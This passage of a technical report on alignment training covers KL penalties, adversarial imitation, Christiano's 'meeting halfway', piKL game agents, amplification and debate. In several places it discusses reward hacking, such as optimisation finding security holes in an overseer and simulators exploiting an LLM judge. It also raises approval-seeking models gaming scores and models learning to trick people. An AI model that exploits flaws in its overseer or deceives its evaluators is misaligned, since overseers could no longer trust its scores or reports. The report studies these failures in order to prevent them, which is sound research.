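| Proxy reward with no limit | −599.0 | −57.38 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | 16.94 |

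Either penalty prevented the disasters in the second row. The choice between them mattered a lot in diabetes care but very little for the chatbot, where the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. Comparing situations adds nothing for a chatbot that answers once, because the model does not affect the prompt. It could matter more for agents that act over many steps. The scores use the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues could pick only because they knew the true reward. A developer who does not know it would probably do somewhat worse.

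### Security holes in the overseer

None of the limits in this section removes the flaw in the reward. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised this problem in an online discussion with Paul Christiano about amplification, in which a person judges a model's work with help from copies of the model. Dai asked what would happen if this overseer had a security hole, meaning an input that makes it give a high score to a bad output. With enough computing power, reinforcement learning would eventually find such an input and reinforce it. An overseer that only provides examples to imitate isn't exposed to this search. Dai suspected that existing systems had avoided the problem mainly because developers had not yet optimised them very hard.

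Christiano suggested two partial defences: a limit like quantilization, with a KL constraint that keeps the model near an attempted imitation, and "meeting halfway", a remedy he had already considered for the problems with imitation itself. He thought both were tricky but might help.

But Christiano's larger point was that developers would have to fix the holes anyway. Searching through many possible actions for the one with the highest score is powerful, and a system that could not do this safely would lose out to competitors that did. Amplification also involves optimisation, because the people inside it search for good answers and the process strengthens that search. An insecure overseer would therefore be in trouble even if training used only imitation.

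Dai replied that search by a training algorithm is more dangerous than search an overseer decides to do. The overseer knows the particular situation, and can choose how many options to consider and avoid generating ones likely to trigger a flaw. The algorithm applies the same pressure in every situation, with only the safeguards its designer thought of beforehand.

Christiano mostly hoped to make the overseer itself harder to fool, by having many copies of it handle small pieces of a question so that no copy sees a complete attack. Dai worried that people could also make mistakes when dividing up the question. Christiano had acknowledged in earlier writing that the approach would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human, not those from the learning process.

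Later measurements give some support to both views. Gold scores fall under stronger optimisation, as Dai feared, and the KL penalty often only postpones the fall. But the pessimistic reward model worked better without a penalty than with one. Christiano's view would predict this, since it implies that keeping the model close to its old behaviour mainly holds it back once the reward model is harder to exploit.

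## Using rewards to imitate people better

Developers can use imitation to constrain a model trained to maximize a reward. Conversely, they can make human-likeness the goal and use reinforcement learning to reach it. Cross-entropy training already optimizes for human-likeness, but only in the situations the demonstrations cover. In games that require planning, it also tends to produce players weaker than the people they copy.

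### Imitation by discriminator

Adversarial imitation learning trains two models, a policy and a discriminator, against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability that a given situation and action came from a person. The policy receives reward when the discriminator classifies its actions as human. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) credits the idea to Ho and Ermon, whose 2016 method is called generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). They drew on generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

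Let $D(s,a)$ be the discriminator's estimate for action $a$ in situation $s$. Let $\rho_E$ be the distribution of situations and actions in the demonstrations, and $\rho_\pi$ the distribution in the policy's own runs. In the form that *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) gives, the discriminator raises the following quantity, and the policy tries to lower it:

$$\min_\pi \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \rho_E}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \rho_\pi}\left[\log(1 - D(s,a))\right]$$

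For a fixed policy, setting the derivative to zero gives the best discriminator:

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

In the example of the assistant that can either answer an ambiguous request or ask what the user means, the demonstrators ask half the time. A common reward for the policy is $\log D$, and the table shows its value for each action.

| How often the model asks | Reward for asking | Reward for answering at once |
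|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.02 | −1.09 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 90% | −1.03 | −0.18 |

A fixed reward for asking would eventually make the model ask every time. The discriminator's reward is higher for asking than for not asking only while the model asks less often than the demonstrators, and it is lower once the model asks more often than they do. When the model matches the demonstrators exactly, $D$ is 1/2 everywhere, so both actions get the same reward.

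According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), GAIL was designed to address the mismatch that causes compounding errors in behaviour cloning. The policy receives rewards in the situations its own mistakes lead to, so it gets practice in them. The drawback is that the policy has to act in the real world or a simulator during training.

The two-player game is hard to keep stable. Suppose the model in the top row reacts so strongly that it starts asking every time. The discriminator then learns that asking suggests a machine, the model stops asking, and the cycle repeats. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano notes that the discriminator can avoid this by training against all the strategies the policy has used so far, not just the latest one. The survey lists another weakness, which appears when demonstrators behave in different ways.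 If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the policy may average the two and hit the obstacle. A policy that matched the data exactly would be optimal under the objective and would avoid this, but training may not reach that optimum.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) applies the idea to language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The discriminator's score counts only if the answer passes the check, so the program determines correctness and human examples shape how the model writes. The discriminator trains only on model answers that passed, because otherwise it could identify the model's answers by their errors and would learn little about style. The method mixes the model's recent answers with older ones to prevent cycling, and it starts training the discriminator 20 steps before the model.

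In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the discriminator compares responses only on features the developer has chosen. Developers can use its score to select the best of several answers or as the reward in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the features cover tone and length but not accuracy, a model can match people perfectly on all of them and still give wrong answers.

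### Meeting halfway

A discriminator does not help a learner that cannot do what the demonstrator does, and it can make the learner's performance worse. In Christiano's example, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the AI cannot learn to do. The discriminator learns that whoever collects a star is human. The AI then keeps trying to collect stars and scores very few points, although it could have scored as well as the person by other means.

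Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes Christiano's remedy, in which the person also changes. The remedy is a game with three roles: Hugh, the human; Arthur, the AI that learns the task; and Eva, another AI that acts as discriminator.

1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva looks at the results and guesses which is whose.
3. Arthur tries to pass as Hugh, with no other information about what the task is.
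4. Hugh tries to pass as Arthur, but he must complete the task every time.
5. They repeat this until Eva can no longer tell them apart, or until Hugh or Arthur can make no further progress.

In the block-tower example, Eva would first learn to tell Hugh and Arthur apart by speed, so Hugh would slow down to Arthur's 10 seconds. Hugh would also have to finish every tower, so Eva could identify Arthur by a collapsed pile. Arthur could pass as Hugh only by stacking slowly and successfully, which is what the developer wanted. In the video game, Hugh would stop collecting stars.

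Christiano says that this procedure can teach Arthur whatever the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do. The intersection can do a task unless Eva can learn to divide the ways of achieving it into two sets, one with no method Hugh can learn and the other with no method Arthur can learn. With such a division, she can always tell them apart, and the intersection cannot do the task. The intersection may be much weaker than either Hugh or Arthur. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but their intersection cannot move at all.

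Playing the full game for every decision would take far too much of Hugh's time, so in normal use Arthur would usually just act. Occasionally, either at random or because another system flags a possible mistake, the process would pause before Arthur's action took effect. Without seeing that action, Hugh would study the situation and Eva's likely judgment, then choose an action that Eva might attribute to Arthur. Eva would then see both actions and guess which was Arthur's. Arthur would get 1 point if Eva guessed wrong and lose 1 if she guessed right. Arthur would choose every action as if it were going to be checked.

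Christiano's case for safety is that this procedure never rewards Arthur for results in the world. Only Hugh chooses actions for their consequences, and he is very unlikely to choose a catastrophic one. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, she has strong evidence that Arthur chose it rather than Hugh, so Arthur has a reason to avoid it.

Hugh probably has the hardest job in the scheme. He has to understand what distinguishes his behavior from Arthur's, which requires a discriminator that can explain its judgments or at least give detailed feedback. He may also need AI help to behave like Arthur. In a video game, for instance, he could give an AI-controlled character instructions such as "move to point X" instead of moving it himself. Eva and Arthur must also stay roughly equal in ability. Even if all this works, Arthur learns to do only what lies in the intersection of his abilities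 and Hugh's, and Christiano is less sure about the further steps needed to use Arthur's full abilities.

### Work that looks original

Christiano's example of the copied picture is a harder problem for a discriminator than for an ordinary judge. An ordinary judge can at least find out how the model made the picture. If the model looked at a painting while drawing, the developer can show the judge that painting. If the model memorised the painting during training, the developer could train it to point out similar pictures in its training data, though the model may lose reward for revealing that it copied.

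A discriminator cannot have a record of the model's internal calculations, because its task is to guess whether a person or a machine made the picture, and the record would reveal the answer. The discriminator would then reject original drawings as confidently as copied ones, and its reward would give the model no reason to prefer originality. Without the record, the discriminator may fail to detect a copy, in which case copying earns as much reward as drawing something new.

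A developer could have people and the model work in the same drawing program, with the same image search, and show the discriminator each log from the program. This would let the discriminator detect a picture that the model had looked up, but not one that it had memorised.

### Simulated users that pass for real ones

Developers of chatbots want simulated users to train and test their products on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained such users with a method called Turing-RL, after Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether an evaluator can tell it from a person. A large language model acts as judge. It sees a real user's past messages, the current conversation and two possible next messages, one from the user and one from the simulator. It rates them from 1 (the user's message is definitely the real one) to 7 (the simulator's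 is), with 4 meaning that it can't tell. If $s$ is the rating, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

A rating of 4 earns 0.5, and ratings of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Wang and colleagues capped the reward because a message that seems much more human than a real person's is probably exploiting the judge, as they had seen in early experiments. Unlike the discriminator in GAIL, the judge is not trained along with the policy. This avoids the cycling problem, but any weakness in the judge remains, and the simulator can learn to exploit it.

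The judge also receives a warning if a message repeats five words in a row from the user's history or the current conversation, and must then decide whether the repetition is a natural quotation or plain copying. This check is practical because the possible sources are short, at about 1,300 words in the chat examples that human judges saw, whereas a similar check for images could not cover every existing picture.

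The simulators started from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and were trained with SFT on real users' messages before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues compared Turing-RL with SFT alone and with two other rewards. Sim-RL rewards a message for making the same points as the real one. Logprob-RL rewards the model for reasoning that makes the real message more probable. The original method added an SFT loss to this reward, but Wang and colleagues removed it because training was more stable without it.

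The experiments used two kinds of data: conversations with chatbots and discussions on Reddit. Turing-RL scored highest on both with a different language model as judge. It also matched the content of real messages about as well as Sim-RL, which was trained specifically to do that. When the simulators trained on chat were tested on conversations about practical tasks, the average ratings were 3.27 for SFT, 3.65 for Sim-RL and 3.86 for Turing-RL.

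Human judges gave a less clear result. Wang and colleagues asked 360 people to pick the real message from pairs of one real and one simulated message, and collected 600 choices for each simulator and type of data. The table shows how often people picked the simulated message.

| Simulator | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 49% | 41% |
| Sim-RL | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

People would pick a perfect imitation exactly half the time, but Wang and colleagues treat a higher percentage as better. On Reddit, both rewards improved the simulator from 41% to about 50%, with no significant difference between them. On chat, SFT alone was already at 49%. Turing-RL's 57% is significantly higher, but it suggests that its messages fit people's idea of a real user better than real users' messages do, which the cap on the reward was meant to prevent. A result near 50% can also mean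 that the judges were bad at telling the two apart. The language model used for evaluation was usually more accurate than the human judges, and Turing-RL was still the hardest for it to detect.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UserLM-R1*, also trained simulated users by SFT followed by reinforcement learning, but their reward does not compare the output with what a real person said. It checks the output's format, then applies a list of criteria, including whether the reply fits the user's profile, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether the user sees through the other side's tricks. The simulated users are meant for training sales and recruitment agents, and a customer who gives in to every sales pitch would be a poor training partner.

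On a test of 220 cases in which an agent used tactics such as false urgency, the 32-billion-parameter version of UserLM-R1 scored 76.6, compared with 60.2 for the best other model. In ordinary conversations it scored 73.5 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.6. Zhang and colleagues write that human raters consistently preferred UserLM-R1, but in whole conversations it won 44 comparisons with DeepSeek-R1, lost 48 and tied 28. When raters judged single replies to manipulative agents, it won 168 to 42.

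These results show that the simulated customer is hard to manipulate and that agents trained with it did better than agents trained with DeepSeek-R1, especially with demanding customers. They are little evidence of whether it behaves like a typical person. Many real customers fall for false urgency, and a company would need a simulator that falls for it as often as they do to estimate how many.

A single score also gives little information about what a simulator should change. In Sun, Zhou and colleagues' *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), the judge adds written criticism, the model tries again with that criticism in its prompt, and training uses the scores of both attempts. This method averaged 0.73 across ten tests of simulating people and understanding their beliefs, compared with 0.68 for reinforcement learning from scores alone and 0.53 before training.

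### Planning with a penalty for unusual play

In board games, a model trained by imitation can predict people's moves fairly well and still play worse than they do. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a chess model that learned from players rated between 1900 and 1999. It predicts 53.2% of their moves but plays hundreds of rating points below them. Strong players think several moves ahead, and a network that picks a move without looking ahead can't fully reproduce this.

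Their method, piKL, adds the planning. The agent looks ahead to estimate how good each move is, but pays a penalty for departing from an "anchor" policy trained by imitation. Player $i$ maximises

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i, \tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the player's expected score, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies, $\tau_i$ is the anchor policy and $\lambda$ is the weight. This is the familiar KL penalty, but the agent applies it while choosing each move and does not change the network's parameters.

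A larger $\lambda$ keeps the agent closer to human play and gives less weight to the score. Jacob and colleagues prove that the divergence from the anchor is at most about the highest possible reward divided by $\lambda$. For scores between 0 and 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, this bound is 10 nats. That is loose, so the evidence for human-like play has to come from experiments.

In chess and Go, standard search with a network trained on human games already works much like this, though with the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Searching 50 lines of play per move raised a chess model's accuracy in predicting human moves from 53.2% to 54.3%, and a Go model's from 57.8% to 58.5%. With well-chosen settings, search also won more than 85% of games against the network alone. Search probably improves prediction because some natural-looking moves fail a few turns later, and good players notice this.

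Diplomacy is a tougher test because it is very hard to win without help from other players. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all reveal their orders at once. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. On each turn, piKL takes up to 30 likely actions for each player from the imitation network and estimates how combinations of them would turn out. It then runs many rounds in which every player shifts towards better actions, subject to the penalty.

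With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitation agents. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction accuracy. Staying slightly closer to human play made the agent stronger because the other players were also human-like.

### Why starting from imitation is not enough

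A simpler approach would be to train an agent by imitation, then let it improve by playing against copies of itself. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that doesn't lose on average to anyone. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* why this fails when players need to cooperate. Many conventions can work, but people use only a few. For example, agents that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

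Starting from imitation does not solve this, because the human data affects only the starting point. Suppose people rarely make a certain harmless move, and it means nothing to them. Two copies of an agent can gradually turn that move into a useful signal, because both copies change together. This raises their score, which doesn't reflect that a human partner wouldn't understand the signal. Over many such changes, the agent comes to rely on conventions that it shares only with itself.

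Bakhtin and colleagues observed this drift in DNVI, an agent that started from imitation and became worse at predicting human moves as self-play went on. Their own agent, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play but kept a fixed human anchor policy and the piKL penalty throughout. It became much stronger and still predicted human moves with high accuracy.

Diplodocus also accounts for differences between people. To predict the other players' moves, it draws $\lambda$ at random for each player from a range of values, so it models some as sticking closely to typical human play and others as mostly maximising their score. After the first turn, Diplodocus itself uses the lowest value in the range, so it looks for strong replies to the human-like play it predicts.

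The tournament against people consisted of 200 games, each with one agent and six humans. The 62 human participants did not know which player was the agent. The table shows average scores, where an equal share would be 14%. "Low" and "High" refer to how strongly training kept Diplodocus close to human play, and the ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Agent | How it learned | Score among AI agents | Score among people | Rank among people |
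|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 13% | 32 |
| DNVI | Self-play starting from imitation | 15% | not tested | not tested |
| BRBot | Playing against imitation agents | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a human penalty | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger human penalty | 28% | 27% | 1 |

The standard error in games with people was about 4 points for most of these agents, so the tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best human players. It does show that DORA, which learned without human data, did much worse with people than the agents that learned with it. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with.

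### Playing Hanabi with human partners

Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They use a limited number of hints to play the cards of five colours in the right order. The maximum score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes scores zero. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) began with an imitation model trained on about 235,000 games from a website.

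The usual next step is to use reinforcement learning to train an agent to be the best possible partner for the imitation model. Hu and colleagues used this method as their baseline, but warned that the imitation model does not respond sensibly to conventions it has never seen, and that reinforcement learning may exploit whatever responses the model gives. The resulting agent can then confuse real people.

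Their alternative, piKL3, first uses piKL to generate games at several skill levels and trains a better model of human play on them. It then trains a partner to play with that model, with a penalty for moves that people would rarely make. During play, it adds a search that changes the partner's move mainly when that move looks like a serious mistake.

| Playing with | Baseline | piKL3 | Human expert |
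|---|---|---|---|
| The human model from its own training | 23.2 | 23.0 to 23.3 (before the search step) | not tested |
| 56 people of mixed ability, one game each | 16.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |
| Experts, over repeated games | 21.2 | 22.2 | not tested |

With the mixed group, both agents scored higher on average than human experts. The standard errors were 1.3 to 1.5 points, so that lead is uncertain, and the difference between the two agents is far too small to mean anything. The experts had never played with these partners and could not agree on conventions in advance. When paired with other experts, they averaged 23.1 and did better than either agent.

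The repeated games give better evidence for piKL3, which got perfect scores in 32% of them, compared with 23% for the baseline. Even there, the differences were not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.058 for perfect games and 0.097 for the average score).

### When is a human model good enough to train against?

It is easy to measure how accurately a model of human behavior predicts single actions, but this measure can miss large differences in overall skill. For example, a chess model that matches a strong player on 39 out of 40 moves but loses its queen on the other has 97.5% accuracy, yet it will lose nearly every game.

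An imitation model can be weaker or stronger than the people it copies. The chess model was weaker, but the Hanabi model averaged 19.7 points when playing with a copy of itself, compared with 15.9 in the human games it learned from. Hu and colleagues had it always play its most likely move, which leaves out many of the occasional mistakes that people make. An agent that trains with such a partner gets little practice at recovering from those mistakes. A developer should therefore compare the model with people on the results of whole games, including how widely they vary, as well as on single moves.

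The same applies to simulated users, which Wang and colleagues tested one message at a time. A simulated customer could pass that test with every message and still buy twice as often as real customers, which would mislead anyone who used it to train a sales agent.

Neither kind of accuracy measures how the human model will respond to behaviour outside its data, which reinforcement learning is likely to produce. The human model then has the same problem as a reward model under strong optimisation, because it stands in for real people and is reliable only near the situations in its data. The best check is to train an agent against the human model, let real people use the agent, and compare the results with the model's predictions. For the Hanabi baseline, the human model predicted a score of 23.2, but the actual score was 2 points lower with experts and 6.5 points lower with the mixed group.

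How much this matters depends on what the developer uses the human model for. The model was poor at predicting how well people would do with the agent. It was much more useful as a training partner, since BRBot learned by playing against ordinary imitation agents and still finished sixth in the Diplomacy tournament.

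## Amplification: learning from a person who consults copies of the model

The chess and Diplomacy agents copied people who could already play well. Some tasks, such as designing a city's transit system or managing the security of a large computer network, have no such demonstrators because no single person can do them or even judge the result. Amplification creates a better demonstrator by letting a person consult many copies of the model being trained. Distillation then trains the model to do directly what the person and the copies did together, and the cycle repeats with the improved model.

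### The loop

Write $M$ for the model and $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for a person who can consult it. To answer a question, $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ works as follows:

1. The person thinks of a subquestion that would help.
2. A copy of $M$ answers it.
3. The person asks more subquestions if needed, then uses the subanswers to write a final answer.

$M$ then trains on the original question and the final answer. At first $M$ answers at random, so the person gets no useful help and $M$ can learn only the simple answers the person can give alone. Once $M$ can give those, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and $M$ learns those answers next.

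Suppose the person always asks three subquestions and $M$ learns to copy the person's answers perfectly. After one round, $M$ answers like one person. After ten more rounds, it answers like a tree of 88,573 people. Paul Christiano calls the limit of this process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Hubinger (2020) points out in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that reaching this limit exactly would take unlimited data, model capacity and training time.

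The approach assumes that a person with several copies of $M$ can do better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small, since $M$ can learn from even a slightly better answer. But Hubinger notes that some problems may need a flash of insight that no tree of smaller questions would produce.

### The 2018 experiments

The first experiments used only imitation. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained small models on five toy tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one task, the model saw a shuffle of up to 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle. The other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and evaluating a long chain of definitions.

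The program never has to look at the whole list. To find where item 5 goes after 12 shuffles, it queries $M$ for the item's position after 6. If $M$ returns position 41, the program queries $M$ for where an item in position 41 goes after 6 more shuffles, and outputs the result. For an odd number of shuffles, it looks up one extra shuffle directly.

Training ran four processes at once:

1. The program answered sample questions with help from $M$, and the researchers recorded each subquestion and final answer.
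2. A second network learned to predict the program's decisions. This was a human model, although the "human" was a program.
3. The second network took over the program's role and, with help from $M$, answered many more questions.
4. $M$ trained on those answers with an imitation loss.

The second network had to keep learning throughout, because the subanswers it received changed as $M$ improved.

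$M$ learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained on correct answers, and used about twice as much computation per question. But amplification needed far less supervision. It consulted the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task to learn how to split questions, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers to learn how to answer them.

Errors can build up from one level to the next, as they do in behaviour cloning. Suppose $M$ adds an error to 1% of the answers it copies. For two or three shuffles, the program needs only direct lookups, so $M$ is right 99% of the time. For four to seven, both subanswers must be right and $M$ must copy the result correctly, which gives $0.99^3$, or 97%. By 32 to 63 shuffles, accuracy falls to $0.99^{31}$, or 73%. In the experiments, accuracy fell only slightly at each level.

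Christiano and colleagues say that these results don't show whether people can split up real questions, or whether a model could learn to imitate them doing so. They also suspect that many applications would need reinforcement learning, with a reward learned from the amplified system.

### Copying the answer or maximising its score

Distillation can thus use either of two training signals. In imitation-based distillation, $M$ learns to give the answer that $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ would give. In approval-based distillation, $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ scores the answers that $M$ gives, and $M$ learns to maximise the score. The person can also ask copies of $M$ for help with the scoring.

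In this example, a question has three possible answers.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ gives the answer | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Score from $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

A perfect copy gives A 70% of the time and B 30%. A model that maximises the score always gives C, which the person would never have thought of. C might be an excellent idea, since people often recognise good ideas they could not have produced, but it might also be a bad idea that sounds convincing.

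Hubinger prefers imitation because its limit, HCH, consists only of people, so developers can reason about what those people would do and give them careful instructions. The limit of approval-based distillation is a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model tries to win the approval of the part of the tree below it. The behaviour of so many approval-seeking models is much harder to predict, and some of them could learn to game the scores.

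William Saunders (writing as William_S, 2019) argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* that the two signals are more similar than they look. He compared two ways to update $M$. The first, which he called the imitation update, takes $M$'s current answer, samples others, and raises the probability of whichever one $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ scores highest. The second is REINFORCE, with the score from $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ as the reward. With unlimited computation and perfect distillation, $M$ would always give the highest-scoring answer under either update, which is C in the example.

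Wei Dai and Rohin Shah objected that the first update is not imitation. Dai asked why an imitator would look for the highest-scoring answer. If the person considers only a few options, perhaps for safety, a good copy should do the same. Shah pointed out that the procedure would work with any reward in place of the score, which makes it a form of reinforcement learning. To imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, a developer would have it answer many questions and train $M$ on those answers, and $M$ would then never give C.

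Saunders replied that the person is free to search through every possible answer for the one with the highest score, so a faithful copy of that person would give C too. A developer could tell the person to search less, but Saunders thought this would be hard to do without making the system less capable. On this account, the shared limit depends on how the person works, because imitation and approval lead to the same answers if and only if the person always searches exhaustively.

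Saunders expected the imitation update to learn faster from good human examples, and the REINFORCE update to do better when the examples were poor or hard to reproduce exactly.

He suggested using both in one system, with different signals for different questions. For a model that plays an Atari game, the questions might be:

- "What is a good action here?" $M$ learns to maximise the answer to "How good is this action?"
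- "How good is this action?" $M$ learns by imitating a person who asks for information about the action's consequences.
- "What is the most useful information about the consequences?" $M$ learns to maximise a rating of how useful the information is.

This chain answered a puzzle that had led him to write the post. Better play does not obviously make a model better at evaluating moves, so improvement could stop after one round. In the chain, reinforcement also improves the information used to evaluate moves, and the improved evaluation gives the player a better reward.

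### Why a one-step problem still needs reinforcement

Shah also wasn't sure what reinforcement learning would add to approval-based distillation. Reinforcement learning usually deals with long sequences of actions, where it is hard to tell which action led to a later reward, but here $M$ gives one answer and gets one score.

Christiano replied that the model still has to write the answer one word at a time. Training therefore needs REINFORCE and a value function, a learned estimate of the final score from any point in an unfinished answer. Shah took this to mean that each word counts as an action and only the last one earns a reward.

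Suppose someone asks whether a bridge is safe for lorries. The model has written "The bridge is", and its answers from that point score 0.6 on average. When it adds "safe", the expected score drops to 0.2 because the overseer knows about a crack. With a value function, training can attribute this 0.4 drop to "safe" and lower that word's probability, instead of penalizing every word in the answer.

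Christiano added that the evaluator could hold a conversation with an AI assistant instead of asking it single questions. The assistant's early replies would then affect what happens later, so training it would be an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. He also said that imitation doesn't have to mean predicting the next word of an example, and that he usually had in mind methods such as training against a discriminator.

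### A subanswer as an action

A developer can score a subanswer on its own or by what the person achieves with it. Hubinger describes the second option as treating the model's answers as actions and rewarding them according to how well the person then performs in some environment. In the earlier notation, the subanswer is the message $m$, the person's final answer is the response $h$, and the reward is $R(x, h)$.

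For example, the person might be asked, "Can the school hall seat everyone at the dinner?" The person asks one copy of $M$ how many tables fit in the hall and another how many people fit at a table, then multiplies the two numbers and compares the result with the guest list. The hall actually fits 20 tables of 8, so it holds 160 people. The second copy correctly answers "8". If the first copy gives a range, the person uses the lower end to be safe.

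The table shows the reward for different answers about the tables, with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Subanswer about tables | Seats, by the person's calculation | 150 guests | 180 guests | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20" | 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Between 18 and 22" | 144 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "22" | 176 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "25" | 200 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The answer "between 18 and 22" earns only half the reward, even though it is true, because of how the person uses it, while the false answer "22" earns as much as "20". If all the training questions were about 150 guests, "25" would earn full reward too. Asking a wide range of questions makes the reward more accurate, but errors that don't change the person's conclusion can still go unpenalized.

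An imitation loss can help when the reward treats "20" and "22" equally. If $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ would answer the subquestion by measuring the hall and saying "20", training $M$ to copy that answer favours "20". But if $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ would say "between 18 and 22", imitation and reward favour different answers. The same conflict arose with the rock-paper-scissors adviser, whose best advice differed from ideal play.

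A reward for the person's performance could also affect how $M$ communicates. Hubinger suggests that $M$ would have to learn to present information in a form that people can use, which might make $M$ easier to oversee. He also warns that training a model to change what people do could encourage it to trick them.

### Hubinger's joint procedure

*Synthesizing amplification and debate* combines an imitation loss with a reward from debate, a game in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. In this version, each debater is an amplified model, so each argument is what a person would say with help from $M$. To save time, a copy of the model can sometimes stand in for the person. *Synthesizing amplification and debate* sets out the following steps:

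1. Draw a question.
2. Have the amplified model make an argument, including what it thinks the answer is. Record how it arrived at the argument, so that others can inspect the process.
3. Ask the amplified model whether this is a sufficient answer. If it isn't, return to the previous step, with the other side making the next argument.
4. When the debate ends, ask whether the odd-numbered or the even-numbered arguments were more helpful. The more helpful side wins.
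5. Train $M$ on the debate reward and on an imitation loss, which measures how far its own answers are from those of the amplified model. A further penalty applies if the amplified model thinks $M$ might do something catastrophic.

Hubinger lists three ways to combine the reward and the imitation loss: adding them with a weight, maximising the reward while keeping the imitation loss below a limit, and including the imitation loss in the reward. These correspond to constructions from earlier in the report, but here the demonstrator changes during training, because the amplified model that $M$ learns to copy improves whenever $M$ does.

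The weights can also change over time, which Hubinger calls annealing. In a simple version, with an imitation weight $w_t$ between 0 and 1, the loss at step $t$ is

$$L_t = (1 - w_t)\, L_{\text{debate}} + w_t\, L_{\text{imitation}}$$

Training ends as pure imitation, whose limit is HCH, if $w_t$ rises to 1, and as pure debate if $w_t$ falls to 0. Debate length has a similar effect, since stopping every debate after the first argument leaves only amplification. Hubinger mostly wanted training to end in imitation because he considered HCH easier to understand than the best strategy in a debate.

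In the discussion of the proposal, Shah suggested that adding a reward might help the model learn useful concepts faster, or might make up for its inability to copy perfectly. Hubinger said his reason was the second. But if the model still can't copy perfectly at the end of training, removing the reward as planned brings back the problem it was there to solve. The robot with the blocks could learn to build towers slowly while the reward was present, then go back to letting them collapse as the reward faded. Keeping some reward, or using imitation only as a limit, would avoid this, but the result would no longer be HCH.

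Hubinger recognises a related difficulty. Training on the reward first helps with later imitation only if doing well in the debate is closely related to imitating HCH well. He thinks debate and other language tasks are good candidates for meeting this condition.

### Does the debate keep its equilibrium?

The case for debate depends on its equilibrium, the point at which neither side can do better by changing its strategy. Self-play should lead the model towards this point, and if honest arguments win there, a developer doesn't need to analyse everything that happens during training.

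Shah doubted that this reasoning carries over to the joint procedure, because the person who stands between $M$ and the reward isn't trying to win the debate. The best strategy for $M$ may be to correct for that person's biases, so the equilibrium may differ from that of an ordinary debate. As a possible defence, Shah suggested that anyone trusted to do this job should be able to turn help from $M$ into true and useful arguments, but he noted that this might conflict with training $M$ to imitate the amplified model.

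Hubinger replied that training was mostly meant to end in imitation anyway, and that he expected $M$ and $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ to become almost the same in the limit. The person would then change very little, and the ordinary equilibrium would return.

The reply works if imitation is nearly perfect, but then the reward is hardly needed. Shah's objection matters most when $M$ imitates badly or when the developer keeps a substantial debate reward to the end of training. In those cases the theory of ordinary debate may not describe the result, and the developer would have to test the model with the people who will use it.

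Another commenter questioned whether the reward would produce a debate. If the judge can recognise a right answer, $M$ earns reward for giving it on either side, so the two sides may agree. If $M$ is weak, the debate may never reach an answer that satisfies the amplified model.

### Training an agent and a question-answerer together

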